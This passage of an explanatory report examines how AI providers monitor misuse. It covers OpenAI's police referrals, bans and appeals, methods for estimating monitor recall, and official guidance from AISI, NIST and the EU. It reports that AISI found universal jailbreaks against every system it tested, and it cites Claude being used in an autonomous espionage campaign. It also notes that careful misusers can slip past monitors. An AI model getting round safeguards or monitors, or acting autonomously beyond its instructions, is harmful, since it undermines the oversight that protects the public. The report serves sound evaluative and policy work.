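The number of flagged accounts would show how selective the reviewers are. If they referred 200 of 400, many of the other 200 might have been close decisions. If they referred 200 of 400,000, the automated system would be producing very many false alarms, and reviewers might have little time for each case.

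Outcomes would help estimate precision, but they are hard to interpret. An arrest does not prove that someone would have attacked, and a case that police closed after talking to the person once may have been a real threat that the conversation defused. Police could still tell OpenAI whether the person had a weapon, had made other threats or was already under investigation. To estimate recall, someone would also have to check whether people who carried out attacks had used ChatGPT beforehand, and whether OpenAI had flagged them.

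OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities allege that for two months he told ChatGPT about plans to murder his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

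The Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The dates imply that police arrested him around June 20, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began, and it cannot be one of the 200 or more that OpenAI counted.

The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man spent nearly eight weeks in custody because of what he typed. The lawyer also argues that OpenAI supplied only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter because a violent message reads differently if the chatbot had been asked to help write a story or had steered the conversation towards violence. A provider that refers someone to the police should preserve the whole exchange so that investigators,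 and later the defence, can read it.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples but has not committed to publishing error rates or the outcomes of referrals.

### Should providers refer more people?

The best argument for a lower threshold for calling the police is that they can find out things the provider cannot. Suppose a conversation suggests a 1% chance that someone is planning an attack, and the police then find a recent weapons purchase and an earlier threat against a school in their records. If that combination is 30 times as common among attackers as among other people who send such messages, the chance rises to about 23%. If the provider waits until the conversation alone is convincing, the police may never make this check.

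A referral to the police can also reach someone who gets around a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did with a second account. The people who set the threshold have a stake in where it is set. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs the non-profit Maiden Labs, told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. Marple sees the shooting as a warning about letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

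A much lower threshold for referral would send the police many more reports about harmless people. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 people a quarter for violent content, and ten of them would go on to attack someone. Its investigators refer the 200 who seem most dangerous, including five of the ten. If the provider had to refer everyone it banned, the police would also receive reports about the other five attackers and 9,795 more people who would never attack anyone. At four hours per case, the additional referrals would occupy about 80 full-time officers, who would still have to work out which five people were dangerous.

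The harm to people who are wrongly referred depends on what the police do. A check of existing records may do them little harm, but a visit by armed officers can be terrifying and is particularly dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. The risk also varies by country, because reporting a user to a police force that persecutes minorities or dissidents could expose them to far worse treatment than the provider intended.

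Referring more users to the police may also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts. Someone frightened by an urge to hurt a relative might tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and the chatbot could encourage them to get help. If they expect to be reported, they may say nothing or use an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Nobody has good figures on how often this would happen, so it is hard to weigh this harm against the attacks that extra referrals might prevent.

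The surveillance objection applies even when every referral is made in good faith. Police would build up records of people who had broken no law but had said disturbing things in private. Governments might then ask providers to report conversations about other subjects, such as plans for an illegal protest. These concerns add to the privacy objection to storing conversations at all.

These objections are strong against reporting every violent conversation or every ban, but weaker against OpenAI's change. OpenAI dropped the expectation that a user would spell out the details of an attack and kept the requirement of a credible and imminent risk. Companies could also send less certain cases to a specialist police unit that checks its records before anyone makes a visit. A false alarm would then do less harm, though the unit would need strict limits on what information it could keep and for how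 long.

### Legal duties to report

Canada's ministers obtained their first changes through a letter of commitments from OpenAI rather than a new reporting law. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, was still calling for "strong national safeguards" (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*).

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which predates the shooting, has a broader rule. It requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Lawmakers wrote the rule mainly for services such as social networks, and it is less clear how it applies to private chatbot conversations.

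US law already requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. That is about 300 times the number of police referrals for violence that OpenAI would make in six months at its third-quarter rate. The difference comes partly from the judgement each kind of report requires. A reviewer can usually tell whether an image is illegal by looking at it, and software can recognise known images, but reporting a planned attack requires predicting what someone will do.

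Privacy rules also limit disclosure. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) says it gives officials user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. A law that required companies to refer weaker cases would need to permit them to disclose the conversations. It would also have to specify which country's police receive the report, how quickly, and whether a company is protected if it makes an honest mistake.

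### Wrongful bans and appeals

Most bans never involve the police, but they can still do serious damage. A student may lose months of notes, and a small business may lose the model its product depends on. If the provider bans every account it has linked to the user, colleagues may lose access too. Kwon acknowledged that the human judgement behind OpenAI's hardest decisions "is not infallible", according to CFJC Today.

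OpenAI accepts appeals and reviews them to confirm the outcome. An appeal can correct a mistake only if the user knows roughly what they are accused of. A novelist whose notice mentions only "violent activity" has no way to explain that the conversation was about a character. But listing every signal would help real attackers avoid detection. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule and the approximate date, and let the user explain the context.

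Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal, because people tend to defend their own decisions. The new reviewer needs the full conversation and the user's history, not just the passages that triggered the flag. When losing access would cause serious harm and the risk is low, the provider could restore limited access during the appeal, for example by letting the user download their work.

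Appeals also give the provider some information about its error rate, but not enough to estimate it well. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and it reverses 40 of the bans. If those reversals were all correct, at least 4% of the bans were wrong. If the people who did not appeal were just as likely to be innocent as those who did, the figure would be 40%. The true rate could be between these figures or outside them, because some innocent people give up and some guilty ones argue convincingly. The provider could get a better estimate by having new reviewers reassess a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

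An appeal to the provider cannot undo an arrest. If the provider discovers that it has referred the wrong person or misread a conversation, it should tell the police immediately and correct any notice it sent to a parent or another company. To do this, it needs a record of everyone it informed and what it told them.

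## Testing whether monitoring works

A provider can estimate how often it bans the wrong people by reassessing a random sample of its bans. Estimating recall, the share of all misuse it catches, is much harder because the provider doesn't know how much it missed.

Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges reveals little about missed misuse when misuse is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 exchanges and find nothing, the true rate of missed misuse could be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would be up to 10,000 missed cases daily. Providers therefore have to estimate missed misuse indirectly.

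### Planting test accounts

One way to test a monitor is to have testers open accounts, behave as misusers would, and count how many of the accounts it catches. Suppose a provider plants 40 accounts and the monitor catches 34. Its measured recall is 85%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%. If the monitor had caught 340 of 400 accounts, the interval would be about 81% to 88%.

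The main problem is that testers can imitate only the misuse they have thought of, and adding more test accounts does not solve it. If a monitor catches about 86% of the kinds of misuse they imitate but only 20% of other kinds, and each group makes up half of all real misuse, its true recall is about 53%.

Test accounts can also be too easy to catch, because a new account that sends only alarming requests stands out more than one with a history of months of ordinary work. The staff who review flags should not know which accounts are tests, because they might examine those more closely. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flagged test account, the provider should count it as a miss. Someone outside the review team also has to make sure that nobody refers a tester to the police.

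The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), suggest testing with substitute tasks when the real task, such as developing a volatile substance, is too dangerous to imitate. The substitutes should be at least as easy as the real task. If the testers have less skill or time than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving them more access or dividing the task into parts.

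Constant bans would also slow the testers down. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the delay from bans separately. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, and adds a time penalty for each ban. The penalty is based on how long a separate team takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Suppose a tester needs 20 hours to get answers to a set of harmful requests and would have been banned five times. If each new account takes six hours, the total is 50 hours.

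The developer then asks experts how many people would persist that long, and estimates how much harm the safeguards prevent. This avoids counting the misusers who went undetected, but it relies on the experts' guesses and assumes that the test requests are representative and that the testers are at least as capable as the people they imitate. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, which excludes the state-backed groups and professional scientists in Anthropic's reports.

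### Comparing two ways of detecting misuse

A provider with two separate ways of finding misusers, such as a text classifier and an analysis of payment and network data, can estimate what share of all misusers each one catches. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the whole population they caught the first time.

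Suppose the classifier finds 60 actors, the account analysis finds 50, and 20 are in both groups. The account analysis found a third of the actors that the classifier found. If it also found a third of all actors, there must be 150:

estimated total = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

| | Found by account analysis | Not found by account analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by classifier | 20 | 40 | 60 |
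| Not found by classifier | 30 | 60 (estimated) | 90 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The provider knows of 90 actors, so it has missed an estimated 60. With numbers this small, chance could easily move the estimate by 40 in either direction.

A more serious problem is that both methods tend to catch the same easy cases. Suppose there are 450 actors, of whom 150 are careless and 300 are so careful that neither method ever finds them. The two methods could find 60 and 50 of the careless actors, with 20 found by both. The estimate would again be 150, and the provider would have no sign that another 300 existed. The estimate is also too low if staff use one method to decide where to apply the other, for example by checking the payment data of everyone the classifier flags.

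Some errors make the estimate too high. If the provider sometimes fails to realise that two accounts belong to the same actor, it may count only ten matches instead of 20, which doubles the estimate to 300. The estimate will also be too high if the two methods detect different kinds of misuse and so rarely find the same people. If a provider is confident that it has matched accounts correctly and that its methods look for similar misuse, the estimate is probably best treated as a minimum.

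### Learning from cases that outsiders find

A provider can also check whether its monitor had already flagged misuse that outsiders report. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian scam group, for example, began with a lead from WhatsApp. If outsiders reported 25 operations that used a provider's model and the monitor had already flagged ten of them, the monitor's recall on those cases would be 40%.

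A monitor's recall on all misuse could be higher or lower than its recall on the cases outsiders report. When a monitor stops an operation before it harms anyone, outsiders usually have nothing to report, so their cases include too many of the monitor's failures. But outsiders also tend to notice large or careless operations, which are easier for the monitor to catch, while quiet misuse may go unnoticed by both.

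Outsiders often can't tell which model someone used, or whether they used one at all. A provider that receives a report months later may have deleted the conversations it would need to check. It should at least record which accounts it flagged and when.

Companies can encourage outsiders to report problems. The draft US guidelines recommend channels for reporting misuse, rewards for finding flaws, and a promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. According to Professional Security, a trade publication, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have published similar advice on programmes for reporting ways around safeguards. These programmes mostly produce reports of weaknesses that someone could exploit, and give little information about how many people have already exploited them.

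### Measuring the time to detection

The delay between the first misuse and its detection matters because a monitor can have high recall and still be too slow. A one-day delay would be excellent for detecting an influence operation that ran for 15 months, but useless for stopping criminals who took over a victim's cloud systems in three hours. Providers should therefore report delays separately for each kind of misuse.

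The provider knows exactly when misuse by a planted account began, but it has to look for the start of real misuse in its records. If it has already deleted the earliest records, a long-running operation will look more recent than it is.

The average detection delay can also mislead, because it leaves out operations that were never detected. Suppose a provider catches 20 operations in one year, each after ten days. The next year it catches another 20 after ten days each, and a new method uncovers ten more that had each been running for 100 days. The average delay rises from ten days to 40, even though the monitoring has improved. To compare the two years fairly, the provider would have to look at similar operations or repeat the same planted tests.

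### What the UK's testers have found

AISI set out what it wants from developers in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers the developer has in mind.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either running tests or assessing the developer's own.
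4. Plan regular retests, since attackers find new methods.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explain why.

AISI also suggests showing the explanation to outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive parts removed.

AISI tests companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it had found at least one universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different harmful requests, for every system it had tested. But finding them had come to take much more work. An expert needed ten minutes to find an attack that produced answers about biological misuse from one leading system, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later.

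Progress was uneven. Some new systems still failed against simple, widely known attacks, and safeguards were often weaker against other kinds of misuse than against biological misuse. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A good result for one company's biology safeguards is therefore weak evidence about its defences against fraud, or about another company's model.

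The seven-hour figure measures how hard it was to get answers. It does not show whether account monitoring would have led the company to notice and ban someone who tried for seven hours. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of an attacker's effort, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

AISI's access to new models depends on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand access. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). A tester that can lose access also has a reason to avoid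 upsetting the companies whose models it tests, even if it never acts on that reason.

Testing a monitor thoroughly requires access to its flags, the reviewers' decisions and the records of earlier cases, as well as to the model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, recommends testing safeguards separately to find the weak ones, and together because safeguards that work alone can fail in combination.

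### Official guidance and legal duties

NIST AI 800-1, a set of guidelines from the US standards agency, deals most directly with misuse monitoring. It recommends that developers look for misuse wherever they offer a model, test their detection systems periodically, including with mock attackers, and document how they judge whether those systems work. It also recommends regular public reports and a standard format for sharing confirmed cases with other developers.

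The guidelines are voluntary and set no minimum recall for monitors. They are also unfinished. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025. An entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the agency as processing the comments since then.

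Newer US guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), recommends checking that monitors work and notifying the government of incidents. It defines incidents as cases where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. That definition excludes misuse such as a criminal instructing an agent to break into a bank, but a company could use the same methods to test its misuse monitors.

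Britain's AISI plans to develop practices with companies that could later inform formal standards, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It says it is not trying to impose requirements.

The European Union's AI Act is binding. It requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to test them against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep assessing a model's risks after release. Like the American guidelines, the code does not set a minimum recall for misuse monitors. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, refers to the code and to California's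 Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

Requiring companies to report incidents cannot by itself fill the gap in the evidence, because a company can report only the incidents it knows about. If the law required nothing more, a company with a poor monitor would have fewer incidents to report than a company with a good one. Requiring companies to test their monitors and disclose the results would avoid rewarding poor monitoring in this way.

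### How much threat reports prove

Most public evidence about misuse comes from the companies' own reports on cases they have stopped. They are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen. Before Anthropic described the virologists' relay, for example, an outsider could only have guessed that such a service existed. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity specialist David Stiefel welcomes Anthropic's September 2026 report for replacing hypothetical arguments with real attempts.

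Stiefel also finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the examples. This is weak evidence that monitoring works, because a company can describe only the misuse it has found. A company that found 20 of 25 serious operations could publish the same report as one that found 20 of 2,000.

Anthropic calls the cases it reports the "most notable and novel" it has identified, so they are not a random sample of the misuse it detects. Ordinary fraud may be far more common and get much less space, so readers can't judge which problem is greatest by the number of pages on each. Martin notes that security experts largely applauded the September report, but that it gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse Anthropic detects. Anthropic's study of banned accounts gives a number, but only for cyber misuse. OpenAI's count of police referrals has similar limits.

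Critics also complain that outsiders cannot check the claims. After Anthropic described the autonomous espionage campaign in November 2025, some security researchers objected that it had not published indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses or signatures of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Without them, defenders had to rely on Anthropic's account, including its estimate of how much of the work Claude had done. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, which made Claude look powerful and the company look vigilant.

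The September 2026 report partly answers this complaint. Martin says that, in contrast to OpenAI's reporting, it includes indicators of compromise and analyses several campaigns in depth. Microsoft's investigation of the Russian-linked campaign also supports part of Anthropic's account, and press reports support part of OpenAI's. Such outside evidence can confirm that an attack or a publication took place, but it rarely shows how much the AI model helped and cannot show how many other operations the company missed.

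Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. Listing the signals that exposed one operation would help the next avoid detection. Conversations may contain victims' data or belong to someone who turns out to be innocent, and publishing too early could interfere with a police investigation. The draft NIST guidelines allow for this by calling for as much detail about safeguards as a company can share without making them ineffective, and AISI accepts that some information is commercially sensitive.

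These reasons are much weaker for aggregate figures. An attacker would learn little from the number of accounts a company banned for fraud, the share that outsiders reported first, or the typical time to detection. The share of planted tests that monitoring catches is more sensitive, because a low figure for one kind of misuse might attract people to it. The company could publish a broad range instead, or wait until it had fixed the weakness.

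Publishing more can also hurt a company's reputation. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that some coverage of the September report would present it as a story about Claude doing harm. Readers might not realise that they knew about the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated it. If governments neither reward nor require such reports, Agranovich expects companies to stop publishing them. A legal requirement would at least prevent companies from looking safer than their competitors because they don't report misuse.

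Someone with confidential access could check the claims without publishing the details. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, comments by Schuett, Williams and colleagues on the first NIST draft, recommended that companies report certain information directly to the government. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* reviews monitoring among other safeguards. A related GovAI paper from September 2026 argues that assessors embedded in a company can examine risks that depend on its internal systems. Such an assessor could plant test accounts without warning the reviewers, choose old cases at random rather than accept the company's selection, and publish only the resulting estimates.
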